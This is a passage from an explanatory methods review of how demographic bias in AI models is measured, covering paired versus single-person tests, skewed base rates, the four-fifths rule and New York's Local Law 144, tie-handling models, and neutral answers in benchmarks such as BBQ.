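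For the unedited faces, preference scores varied most by age and body type. The standard deviation of the groups' average scores was 0.075 for age and 0.069 for body type, compared with 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. The models described elderly and obese people less favourably than others.

About 15 of the edited attributes accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift, and clothing had the largest effects. Worn or distressed clothes lowered φ by 0.15 to 0.17, depending on the age group, and smart casual clothes raised it by 0.08 for young people and 0.17 for elderly people. The clothing images show the whole body, while the originals show only the head and shoulders, so the framing may account for part of these shifts.

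The effect of an edit also depended on the word pair. Averaged over all the edits, φ rose by 0.244 for "stylish" over "unstylish" and by 0.114 for "wealthy" over "poor", but hardly changed for "honest", "loyal" or "trustworthy". Not all of this is bias, because a model that calls a well-dressed person stylish may be describing the picture correctly. If the image generator dressed VIGNETTE's Mafia portraits in suits, that could help explain their high status scores, though probably not their high honesty scores.

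Kolli and colleagues conclude that age amplifies the effect of clothes, but the groups' different starting scores could also explain the result. If a business outfit brings everyone to roughly the same score, people who started lower gain more. Worn clothes would also lower their scores less, because those scores had less room to fall. The results for body type fit this explanation. Business clothes raised φ by 0.167 for obese people and 0.094 for thin people, while worn clothes lowered it by 0.137 and 0.182 respectively. Comparing the groups' scores after each edit, as well as the shifts, would show whether the outfit had narrowed the gap between them.

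The choice of poles needs care in StylisticBias too. Its favourable words include "home owner", "obedient" and "extraverted", with "renter", "unruly" and "introverted" as their opposites.

### Judging people together or alone

A small difference in a single-person test like StylisticBias can become an extreme one in a paired test like VIGNETTE. Suppose a model calls group A friendly in 95% of answers about A alone and group B friendly in 90% of answers about B alone, a difference of five points. When the two appear together, the model might still pick A as friendly and B as unfriendly every time, which would give A a polarity score of +100 and B a score of −100.

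The direction of a bias can also change. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the faces in real photographs to vary race and gender, then showed models the edited photos both in pairs and one at a time. GPT-5 tended to pick the male version when asked which of two people looked more educated, but it gave women higher education levels on average when it judged each photo separately. The single-photo question also stated the person's occupation, so the pairing may not be the only cause of the reversal.

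Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave models the same rating task with tweets shown alone and side by side. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English, each matched with a version in Standard American English. Models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on six pairs of opposite traits, such as intelligence and stupidity. Even when rating each tweet alone, the models generally gave the standard versions higher scores for favourable traits and lower scores for unfavourable ones. When they rated the two versions side by side, the gaps widened for most traits in all three main models, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size grew by 52%. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase.

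Paired tests may therefore overstate bias in a system that describes one person at a time, such as an image captioner, while single-person tests may understate it in a system that ranks job candidates.

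## Skewed base rates

A test's base rate is the overall share of exposures in which the model picks or approves someone. It is always 50% in a paired test and always low in a choice from a long list, but it can be close to 0% or 100% in a yes-or-no test about one person. When the base rate is far from 50%, the apparent size of a gap between two groups depends heavily on whether the tester subtracts one rate from the other, divides one by the other, or compares their odds.

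### Rare and near-certain picks

Suppose one model shortlists 1% of group A and 2% of group B, another shortlists 50% and 51%, and a third shortlists 98% and 99%. Each model picks one more person per hundred from group B than from group A.

| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2.00 | 0.99 | 2.02 |
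| 50% and 51% | 1 point | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 point | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.02 |

Each figure compares the second group with the first. The difference in selection rates best shows how many people a bias affects. With 1,000 applicants from each group, all three models shortlist ten more from the second. The ratio of selection rates shows applicants' relative chances, and in the first row the second group is twice as likely to be shortlisted. In the last row the ratio is almost 1, although the first group is twice as likely to be rejected.

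The odds ratio is 2.02 at both ends of the scale because odds are symmetric between picks and non-picks. But it is harder to interpret, and readers often mistake it for a ratio of rates. This mistake is harmless when the rates are 1% and 2%, but serious when they are in the middle of the scale.

Log odds are most useful when a test mixes easy and difficult questions. Suppose a demographic label adds 0.5 to the log odds of "yes" on every question. This raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but 95% only to 97% and 99% only to 99.4%. If most questions have obvious answers, the average gap in percentage points will be small, even though the label adds 0.5 to the log odds on every question.

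Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found skewed base rates in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used 70 written requests, such as for a mortgage, a work visa or parole, and varied the age, gender and background of the person concerned. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" in English or Dutch, and the researchers converted the log probabilities of the two words into a probability of "Yes". Each request included arguments on both sides, but the models gave many of them a near-certain answer whoever the person was.

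Huijzer and Chen therefore calculated their averages twice, once over all 70 requests and once over only those with an average probability of "Yes" between 5% and 95%. These are the widest gaps between any two groups when the prompt stated the person's background and gender outright:

| Model and language | Widest gap, all 70 requests (points) | Widest gap, filtered requests (points) | Requests left after filtering |
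|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 4.38 | 9.63 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 5.56 | 16.29 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, English | 2.61 | 10.22 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 3.70 | 19.48 | 10 |

For GPT-4o in Dutch, both gaps are between African-American people, whom the model favoured, and European-American people. The two averages imply that the gap on the other 60 requests was only about 1.1 points. The gaps were smaller when only a name indicated the person's background and gender, but filtering widened them too, for example from 1.26 to 3.13 points for GPT-4o in English.

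Filtering also changes which model looks more biased. In both languages, GPT-3.5 has the wider gap over all 70 requests, but GPT-4o has the wider gap after filtering. Part of this reversal could come from the filter leaving a different set of requests for each model. But the researchers also fitted a regression on the log-odds scale, and GPT-4o has the larger coefficient there too. In English, the coefficient for African-American compared with European-American people is 0.157 for GPT-3.5 and 0.327 for GPT-4o. In Dutch the two models are nearly level, at 0.38 and 0.41.

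Which average to use depends on how an agency uses the model. If its cases resemble the full set of 70, most will have a clear answer and the smaller figure is relevant. If it consults the model only about borderline cases, the filtered figure is closer to what applicants would experience, although ten requests are a small sample for an estimate.

The filter uses the average over all groups, so it can remove requests with large gaps between groups. If a model gives a probability of 100% to five backgrounds and 76% to the sixth, the average is 96%, and the filter removes the request despite the 24-point gap. A tester could avoid this by keeping every request on which at least one group falls between the limits.

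### Common and rare labels

The conflict between differences and ratios is older than the current benchmarks. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) looked for the labels with the strongest gender bias among the thousands in a large image dataset. Software had tagged the images with labels such as "car", "beautiful" and "basketball", as well as "man" and "woman". For each label, the researchers subtracted its association with "woman" from its association with "man".

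They repeated the calculation with several measures of association. One was the plain percentage of men's or women's images that carry the label. Another was pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how often two labels occur together relative to how often they would do so by chance. When one PMI value is subtracted from the other, the label's overall frequency cancels out, leaving

PMI gap = ln(label's rate in images of men ÷ label's rate in images of women)

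The PMI gap is the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, so it can rank labels differently from the difference between those rates. Suppose one label appears on 40% of men's images and 30% of women's, and another on 0.2% and 0.1%. The first label has the larger difference (10 percentage points against 0.1), but the second has the larger PMI gap (0.69 against 0.29).

The choice of metric had a large effect on the rankings. Only seven of the 100 labels with the largest gaps under a variant of PMI were also in the top 100 under the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which measures how much two sets of images overlap. Aka and colleagues argued that a good metric should detect gender bias equally well for "car" and for "Nissan Maxima", even though the first label is much more common. They recommended normalised PMI, which divides each association by a term that depends on frequency. With the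 usual version of that formula and equal numbers of men's and women's images, the gaps in the example are 0.16 for the common label and 0.10 for the rare one, which are of the same order of magnitude.

This correction matters less in a forced-choice test, because the tester decides how often each identity appears. It still matters when someone ranks traits or activities that the model assigns at very different rates.

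### The number of options

The number of options sets the base rate in a forced-choice test. Gillani and Baig's physician-choice audit, in which the models recommended one doctor out of five, found a 2.5-point preference for women. The same number of points would mean less in a two-option test:

| Chance rate | Two rates 2.5 points apart | Gap as a share of the chance rate | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
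|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (five options) | 21.25% and 18.75% | 12.5% | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 50% (two options) | 51.25% and 48.75% | 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 |

With two options, a ratio of 1.13 requires a split of about 53 to 47, a gap of six points. Thresholds in percentage points have the same problem. The audit's equivalence bounds of ±1.5 points are 7.5% of the chance rate with five options but only 3% with two, so a tester who copied them into a paired test would set a much stricter standard for parity.

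Knowing how the effect of a fixed preference changes as the list grows helps us compare tests with different numbers of options. The Bradley–Terry model extends to longer lists by making each option's probability of being picked equal to its worth divided by the total worth of all the options. Suppose one identity has a worth of 1.5 and every other option has a worth of 1.

| Options | Rate for the favoured identity | Rate for each other option | Difference | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
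|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 27.3% | 18.2% | 9.1 points | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 7.3% | 4.9% | 2.4 points | 1.5 | 1.54 |

The ratio of rates stays at 1.5, while the difference and the odds ratio both fall. So no single scale is best for every skewed base rate. If yes-or-no questions vary in how obvious the answer is, a constant preference is more likely to produce a constant odds ratio. If lists vary in length, the ratio of rates is the better choice, provided the groups being compared appear in the same lists.

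### Uneven opponents

Selection frequency also depends on which opponents an identity meets. In Model 1, B wins 20% of its comparisons with A and 50% of its comparisons with C, so its selection frequency is 35% when it meets them equally often. If it meets C three times as often as A, the result is

(20 + 3 × 50) ÷ 4 = 42.5%

If it meets A three times as often as C, the result is 27.5%. The model's preferences are the same in all three cases.

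This kind of imbalance can arise when a tester draws a random sample of pairs or takes them from real lists of applicants. It can make two identities look different when the model treats them alike. Suppose a tester runs 50 comparisons of A with B, 100 of A with C and 150 of B with C, and Model 1 keeps its usual win rates:

| Identity | Picks | Exposures | Selection frequency | Fitted strength | Balanced selection frequency |
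|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 150 | 80.0% | 1.39 | 80% |
| B | 85 | 200 | 42.5% | 0 | 35% |
| C | 95 | 250 | 38.0% | 0 | 35% |

B scores 4.5 points more than C only because A, the strongest opponent, accounts for 25% of B's comparisons and 40% of C's. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. Worths of 4 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C reproduce all three totals, so B and C are equally strong. The last column shows these strengths as percentages, calculated by averaging each identity's fitted win rates with equal weight for every opponent.

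A simpler correction is to average the observed win rates with equal weights, which also gives 35% for B and C. This method does not assume that each identity has a single strength, so it works for Model 3 too. But it needs results for every pair, and it gives a pair with five comparisons as much weight as a pair with 500.

The Bradley–Terry model can estimate the result for a pair that was never compared from each member's results against shared opponents. If the tester never compared A with B in Model 1, A's and B's results against C would correctly imply that A beats B 80% of the time. In Model 3, without the comparisons between A and C, the fitted model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, because A usually beats B and B usually beats C. A actually loses 80% of those comparisons. The error can't be detected from the remaining data because the compared pairs form no closed loop.

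The method also needs a chain of comparisons that links all the identities. VIGNETTE never pairs an age label with a religious one, so a tester could not put the strengths of "old" and "Buddhist" on the same scale.

When two groups differ in size, members of the smaller group meet the other group more often, even if the pairing is random. Suppose a tester draws random pairs from a pool that is 10% women, and the model picks the man in 60% of mixed pairs and has no other preference. Women's selection frequency is then 41%, but men's is 51% because they mostly meet other men, so someone who looked only at the men's figure would see almost no bias.

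### Parity or population shares

The comparisons so far have used parity as the standard, meaning that equally suitable people should have equal chances. Another possible standard is the real-world rate. If 10% of the people in an occupation are women, someone might argue that an unbiased model should associate the occupation with women 10% of the time.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotype bias as a consistent association between a group and a trait, and deviation bias as a gap between the shares in the model's output and those in the real population. To examine both, the researchers asked four models to write profiles of people that included political affiliation, religion, sexual orientation, social class and occupation. The prompts either stated each person's gender, ethnicity or age group or implied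 it with a name.

A model can treat groups alike and still misrepresent the population. When names were the only clue, GPT-4o-mini described people of every ethnicity as liberal nearly 100% of the time, which is close to parity but nothing like the population. Command R+ failed on both parity and population shares. It described 24.6% of men and 4.4% of women as conservative, and even the men were liberal in 70.6% of its profiles, far above the real figure.

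Population shares are a sensible standard when the output is meant to represent a population, as with simulated survey respondents or illustrations of a country's workforce. A model that gave every religion an equal share of American profiles would misrepresent the US population. Wang and colleagues also argue that without real-world data it is hard to tell whether an association is a bias or accurately describes how groups differ.

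Parity is the better standard for decisions about individuals. If 90% of programmers are men, that share doesn't indicate which of two equally qualified applicants would do the job better. The existing shares may also result from past discrimination, which a model would help preserve by reproducing them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn against relying on real data alone.

Even for factual guesses, population shares can be a misleading target. Suppose 10% of programmers are women, and a tester shows a model pairs of one man and one woman and asks which is the programmer. A model at parity would pick the woman in 50% of pairs, and a model that matched the population would pick her in about 10%. But without other clues, the man is more likely to be the programmer in every pair, so a model that maximised accuracy would never pick the woman.

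The same reasoning could explain some of the extreme results in the profile study. When the prompt stated a person's ethnicity, Llama 3.1 70B described every Black and Hispanic person as Christian. Christianity is the most common religion in both groups in the United States, so a model that always gave the likeliest answer would produce this result even if it had learned the true percentages. Asking the model how many of 100 such people are Christian would test more directly what it has learned. However, choosing the likeliest answer cannot explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet described none of the Hispanic people as heterosexual when names were the only clue to ethnicity.

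Anyone who uses population shares must also choose a population, such as all residents, everyone in the occupation, everyone qualified for it or everyone who applied. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, recounts a dispute over this kind of comparison at an Alaskan salmon cannery. Nonwhite workers held many of the cannery jobs and few of the other positions, and a lower court had accepted statistics showing this as initial evidence of discrimination. In 1989 the Supreme Court disagreed and required the workers to show that a specific hiring practice had caused the imbalance. It reasoned that otherwise many employers would have no practical option except racial quotas.

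Selection rates avoid part of this difficulty by comparing only actual candidates, but equal rates do not produce equal numbers when the groups differ in size. If 80 men and 20 women apply for ten jobs, equal selection rates mean hiring eight men and two women. Hiring five of each would give selection rates of 25% for women and 6.25% for men.

### The four-fifths rule and the impact ratio

The best-known test of selection rates in US employment law is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically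 significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on too few people.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same calculation and calls the result an impact ratio. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Unlike the federal rule, the law sets no threshold for an acceptable ratio.

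Both calculations depend on which outcome the tester counts. If a tool shortlists 2% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The rejection rates are 98% and 97%, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.99, which would pass easily. The odds ratio shows the same disparity whichever outcome is counted. It is 0.66 for selection and 1.52 for rejection, which are reciprocals and therefore equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale.

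The rule is also much stricter at low selection rates than at high ones. For two groups of equal size, the boundary falls here:

| Average selection rate | Rates at a ratio of 0.8 | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% and 1.8% | 0.4 points | 1.26 |
| 20% | 22.2% and 17.8% | 4.4 points | 1.32 |
| 50% | 55.6% and 44.4% | 11.1 points | 1.56 |
| 90% | 100% and 80% | 20 points | Infinite |

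If two groups are the same size and their average selection rate is above 90%, a tool cannot fail the four-fifths test, even if every rejected person comes from the same group. At very low rates, a single decision can determine the result. With 200 applicants per group, rates of 2% and 3% mean that the tool selects four people from one group and six from the other, which fails the test. If it had selected five instead of six, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, which passes.

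Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, Local Law 144 counts the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. This sets the base rate near 50%, although an employer may interview only the top few percent. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower:

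| Cut-off | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| Top 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |

The published audit would show a ratio of 0.85, while the ratio for the employer's interviews would be 0.66. An audit at the cut-off the employer uses would be more informative.

Researchers can calculate the same ratio from a forced-choice test. In Rozado's comparisons of a man and a woman for favourable outcomes, the men's selection frequency divided by the women's is 0.77. The preference for women in the physician-choice audit gives a ratio of roughly 0.9, which would pass the four-fifths rule even though the effect exceeded the researchers' own bounds. Neither result would legally establish adverse impact, because the candidates are fictional and no employer used the models to choose between them.

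### Legal status in 2026

The Uniform Guidelines lost much of their official support in 2026. On June 9, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, which pressures employers to make race-based decisions. In its view, the law covers only practices that indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

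Other agencies began to remove the Guidelines from their rules. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted references to them from its hiring regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), a final rule that took effect on October 26, withdrew the department's requirements for federal contractors. The trade publication HR Daily Advisor points out that the rule also eliminated the department's only regulations containing the Guidelines.

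The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, plans to withdraw its version too. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, but warns that such dates often slip. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review.

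Withdrawing the Guidelines does not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind them, which still lets a worker challenge a practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Office of Legal Counsel interprets these steps in ways that favour employers, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautions employers against treating the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools.

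Title VII contains no four-fifths threshold, so a ratio of 0.79 or 0.81 does not settle whether a violation occurred. The withdrawal of federal guidelines does not repeal city laws such as Local Law 144. According to National Law Review, a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools, so employers who operate in several states may have to meet the strictest local standard.

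## Ties, refusals and neutral answers

Some comparisons in a forced-choice test end in a tie, with no winner. The model may refuse to answer, or select a neutral option such as "unknown" if the tester offers one. A reward model may give both sentences in a pair the same score. A model may also pick the first option in both orders, so its choice reverses when the tester swaps the two people. Some current models tie in more than 90% of comparisons between demographic groups, and how a tester counts those ties can matter as much as the choice of statistic.

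### Ways to count a tie

Suppose a model compares A with B 100 times. It picks A six times, picks B four times and ties 90 times.

| Treatment of ties | A's share | B's share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60% | 40% | Whom the model picks when it picks someone |
| Split them equally | 51% | 49% | How often each would win if a coin toss settled every tie |
| Count them as non-picks | 6% | 4% | How often the model picks each identity at all |
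| Give them all to B | 6% | 94% | How often A wins outright, and how often it does not |

Dropping the ties makes the model look moderately biased, but the 60% figure is based on only ten picks. An unbiased model that made ten picks would split them at least this unevenly about three times in four. A model that never tied and picked A 60 times out of 100 would also score 60%, but its score would be much stronger evidence of bias.

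Splitting the ties has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a lean in the few answers where the model does choose. A model that declines 90% of the time but leans 60–40 when it chooses gets the same 51% as a model that always chooses and leans 51–49. Readers therefore need the tie rate to interpret either percentage.

Testers usually give all ties to one side by accident, when they count the wins for one option and treat every other result as a win for the other. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test of reward models, the 176 pairs on the male side included any in which the two versions scored the same. Exact ties are probably rare when scores have many decimal places, but under this rule a reward model that gave both versions the same score in every pair would appear to favour men every time.

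### Models with a tie parameter

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability. Ameli and colleagues describe the two best-known versions. In both, wᵢ and wⱼ are the worths of the two options, and the parameter ν controls how common ties are.

Davidson's model, from 1970, is

- probability that i beats j = wᵢ ÷ (wᵢ + wⱼ + ν√(wᵢwⱼ))
- probability of a tie = ν√(wᵢwⱼ) ÷ (wᵢ + wⱼ + ν√(wᵢwⱼ))

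The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, is

- probability that i beats j = wᵢ ÷ (wᵢ + νwⱼ)
- probability of a tie = wᵢwⱼ(ν² − 1) ÷ ((wᵢ + νwⱼ)(νwᵢ + wⱼ))

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas differ. Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge cannot perceive very small differences and declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Davidson started from the principle that the ratio of two options' win probabilities should equal the ratio of their worths, a property the Rao–Kupper model lacks.

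For the example, Davidson's model gives

A's worth ÷ B's worth = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

The Rao–Kupper model gives

A's worth ÷ B's worth = √((6 ÷ 94) ÷ (4 ÷ 96)) = 1.24

The Rao–Kupper calculation counts ties as non-picks, divides A's odds by B's, and takes the square root. If the model had picked A 60 times and B 40 times with no ties, this method and Davidson's would both give a ratio of 1.5. Adding ties leaves Davidson's ratio for a single pair unchanged but lowers the Rao–Kupper ratio towards √1.5, or about 1.22, because under a threshold model frequent ties are a sign that the options are close.

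Both models reproduce the 6, 4 and 90 exactly, so it takes results for three or more identities, not just one pair, to show which is right. Under Davidson's model, the ratios of wins to losses multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 3 to 2 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A should beat C by 3 to 1, however many ties there are.

A single tie parameter may not be enough, because it implies that all evenly matched pairs tie equally often. On a large set of human votes between chatbots, Ameli and colleagues found that both models had errors of more than 10% in fitting the ties. Letting the parameter vary from pair to pair reduced the error by two orders of magnitude. A bias test could easily need the same flexibility. A generative model might show no preference between Black and White people or between Greek and German people, but refuse far more often to choose in the first case.

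Chatbot rankings have often used the simpler method of splitting ties, and developers who train language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers commonly discard pairs of similar quality. Rao and Kupper objected to ignoring "the information contained in the no-preference class". Chen and colleagues found some support for this objection. Adding tied pairs made standard preference training less effective, but this did not happen when they replaced the Bradley–Terry model in the training method with either of the tie models.

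### Counting ties as non-picks

Dividing picks by exposures, as VIGNETTE's formulas do, counts every tie as a non-pick. This lowers selection frequencies, as it probably did for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It can also create patterns in the other statistics that don't come from favouring one group.

With PairComp, ties can make two identities each appear disadvantaged by the other's presence, even when the model favours neither. Suppose A and B tie in half of their comparisons and split the rest evenly, and each splits evenly with C, without ties. A's selection frequency is then 25 against B and 50 against C, so PairComp(A, B) is −25. By the same calculation, PairComp(B, A) is also −25. Dropping or splitting the ties would give zero for both.

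Refusals could affect how real scores are interpreted. If a model split its choices evenly between all groups but declined to choose in 60% of comparisons between Black and White people, both groups would score −0.3. Raj and colleagues treat that score as a possible sign of racial bias.

Polarity scores change when a model declines more often for unfavourable words. Suppose a model is asked 100 times whether A or B is friendly, and it always answers, picking A 60 times and B 40 times. When asked 100 times which is unfriendly, it declines 80 times, picking A 5 times and B 15 times in the rest.

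| Treatment of ties | A: friendly, unfriendly | B: friendly, unfriendly | Polarity of A | Polarity of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as non-picks | 60, 5 | 40, 15 | +55 | +25 |
| Split equally | 60, 45 | 40, 55 | +15 | −15 |
| Drop | 60, 25 | 40, 75 | +35 | −35 |

The model disfavours B on both words, but B's polarity is positive if ties count as non-picks. With enough refusals on unfavourable words, every group in a benchmark would have a positive score, and a reader might conclude that the model favours every group. The difference between A and B is more robust. It is 30 points whether the tester splits the ties or counts them as non-picks, because splitting adds the same amount to both groups' pick rates.

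VIGNETTE's log-odds ratio has a similar problem with activities. Suppose a model declines to choose half the time for one activity and never for the others. An identity selected in half of the answered comparisons for every activity then scores ln(25 ÷ 75) − ln(50 ÷ 50), or −1.10, for the first activity, so every such identity appears under-selected for it.

### Isolated and comparative questions

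In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared question formats and, as part of that work, studied what happens when a model can decline to answer. They rewrote existing bias benchmarks to give each item an isolated and a comparative version. An isolated question is about one person or statement, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. The comparative version is whether the school should hire Mary or James.

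Their main results cover ten open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters and five benchmarks:

- **StereoSet and RedditBias** ask which of two sentences describes a more unusual scenario, where one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it.
- **BBQ** asks which of two people did something when the text does not settle the question.
- **DiscrimEvalGen** asks who should receive an advantage.
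- **DecodingTrust-Toxicity** asks who is more likely to have written a toxic sentence.

The researchers collected 25 answers to every prompt and asked the comparative questions in both orders. By default, the models reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers measured bias with the parity gap, the preference score for one target minus the score for the other. For comparative questions with two options, a gap of 60 points means an 80–20 split.

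The gaps were usually much larger for comparative questions than for isolated ones. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose a man or a woman to receive an advantage, the gap was 77 points in favour of women, but it was close to zero with isolated questions. Models also attributed toxic sentences overwhelmingly to men when they had to choose. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the exceptions, with a larger gap for toxic sentences in the isolated version.

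Marcuzzi and colleagues describe comparison as a catalyst for latent discrimination, but part of the difference between isolated and comparative results comes from how the isolated scores are calculated. For isolated questions, they divide each target's rate of "yes" by the sum of the two rates. If a model approves 90% of women and 80% of men, the scores are 52.9% and 47.1%, a gap of about six points, even if the same slight preference would decide every direct comparison. A model that approves everyone has an isolated gap of zero, regardless of whom it would choose if there were only one job.

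When the text contained enough information to answer the question, the difference between the formats mostly disappeared, and the gap on BBQ never exceeded five points in either format. Removing the step-by-step reasoning also reduced most comparative gaps, with GPT-OSS-120B's gap on RedditBias falling from 77 points to zero. Reasoning therefore does not reliably make a model more even-handed, at least when the prompt still requires it to choose.

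The meaning of a gap also depends on the benchmark. A model may label a sentence unusual because the situation it describes is uncommon, which is different from rating one group as more deserving of a job than another.

### Adding a neutral option

Marcuzzi and colleagues then let the models decline, adding "Prefer not to answer" to the comparative questions and "Skip" to the isolated ones. These are the averages over the ten models for comparative questions about gender:

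| Benchmark | Neutral answers | Gap without a neutral option (points) | Gap with a neutral option (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 6% | 59 | 60 |
| RedditBias | 20% | 72 | 76 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | 29% | 89 | 94 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 87% | 26 | 19 |
| BBQ | 95% | 23 | 12 |

When asked who should receive an advantage, Qwen3.5-27B took the option to decline 98% of the time, while Llama 4 Scout took it 38% of the time. In the isolated version of the same benchmark, no model skipped more than 16% of the questions.

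The neutral option changed the gap by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the option has only a marginal effect and rarely shifts a gap by more than five points. On DiscrimEvalGen, the gap fell from 49.6 to 17.0 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 77.4 to 32.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. The conclusion holds well for StereoSet, but the models hardly ever declined there. On the two benchmarks where they declined most, 15 of the 20 gaps changed by at least five points, and 13 of those became smaller.

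#### How the appendix scores neutral answers

For comparative questions, the researchers drop neutral answers and calculate each target's share of the remaining picks. If all 25 answers to a prompt are neutral or invalid, they give each target a score of 0.5, so the gap for that prompt is zero. A smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the remaining picks were more even.

The method drops ties when a prompt has at least one pick and in effect splits them when it has none. If a model declines all 25 times, the prompt's gap is zero, but if it declines 24 times and picks the woman once, the gap is 100 points. For isolated questions, however, "Skip" stays in the denominator and counts as a non-pick.

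This scoring rule could explain the fall from 49.6 to 17.0. If about two-thirds of the prompts received only neutral answers, an unchanged gap of 50 points on the rest would give an average of about 17. The picks may also have become more balanced, and we can't tell from the published averages which happened.

On BBQ, the same model declined 99.5% of the time, leaving an average of one pick for every eight prompts. The overall gap fell from 24.2 points when the model had to choose to a reported 8.2 when it could decline, but the remaining picks were more lopsided. At most one prompt in eight can contain a pick, and the others contribute zero, so an overall gap of 8.2 points requires a gap of at least about 60 points on the prompts with a pick, even after allowing for rounding.

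This supports Marcuzzi and colleagues' broader argument that a high rate of neutral answers can conceal a skew. They also show that ranking models by how often they decline is a poor substitute for ranking them by their gaps. On BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, the two rankings had no top-five models in common. But a skew in 0.5% of answers affects far fewer people than a skew in all of them, and the questions on which a model that usually declines still picks someone may be unusual. We need both the tie rate and the split among the picks to judge how serious the bias is.

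### Claims to choose at random

A model that must choose between two people sometimes writes in its reasoning that it will pick at random. If it did, it would choose the same person in both presentation orders about half the time. This would happen every time if the model always chose the same person, and never if it always chose the same position.

Marcuzzi and colleagues examined the pairs of answers in which both contained a keyword indicating a random choice. Random choice would be expected to produce 50% agreement, but the rate was above 55% for 45 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark and below 45% for the other five.

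The researchers admit that keyword matching is a brittle way to identify such answers. Agreement between orders also doesn't measure bias towards a group, because a model could consistently pick Mary for one job and James for another, and reach 100% agreement while choosing men and women equally often. The test does show that the models' claims to choose at random were unreliable.

In a second test, the researchers told the models outright to give a random answer. Several barely changed. Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 71.8 points in favour of women on DiscrimEvalGen, down from 77.4. The paper describes most models as behaving much as they did without the instruction, but some responded strongly to it:

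| Model | StereoSet, normal prompt | StereoSet, told to be random | Toxicity, normal prompt | Toxicity, told to be random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 62.8 | 62.8 | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 2.8 | 84.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 57.2 | −5.2 | 87.8 | 21.6 |

The normal-prompt columns give the size of the gap but not its sign. A model that always picked the first option would have a gap of zero once the tester averaged over both orders, so a gap of zero would not prove that a model had chosen randomly.

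### BBQ's bias score

The original version of *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 58,492 questions built around documented stereotypes, and each one includes a neutral option. One text mentions a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and the question asks who was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown" or one of nine equivalent phrases. The other version adds a sentence that identifies the forgetful person.

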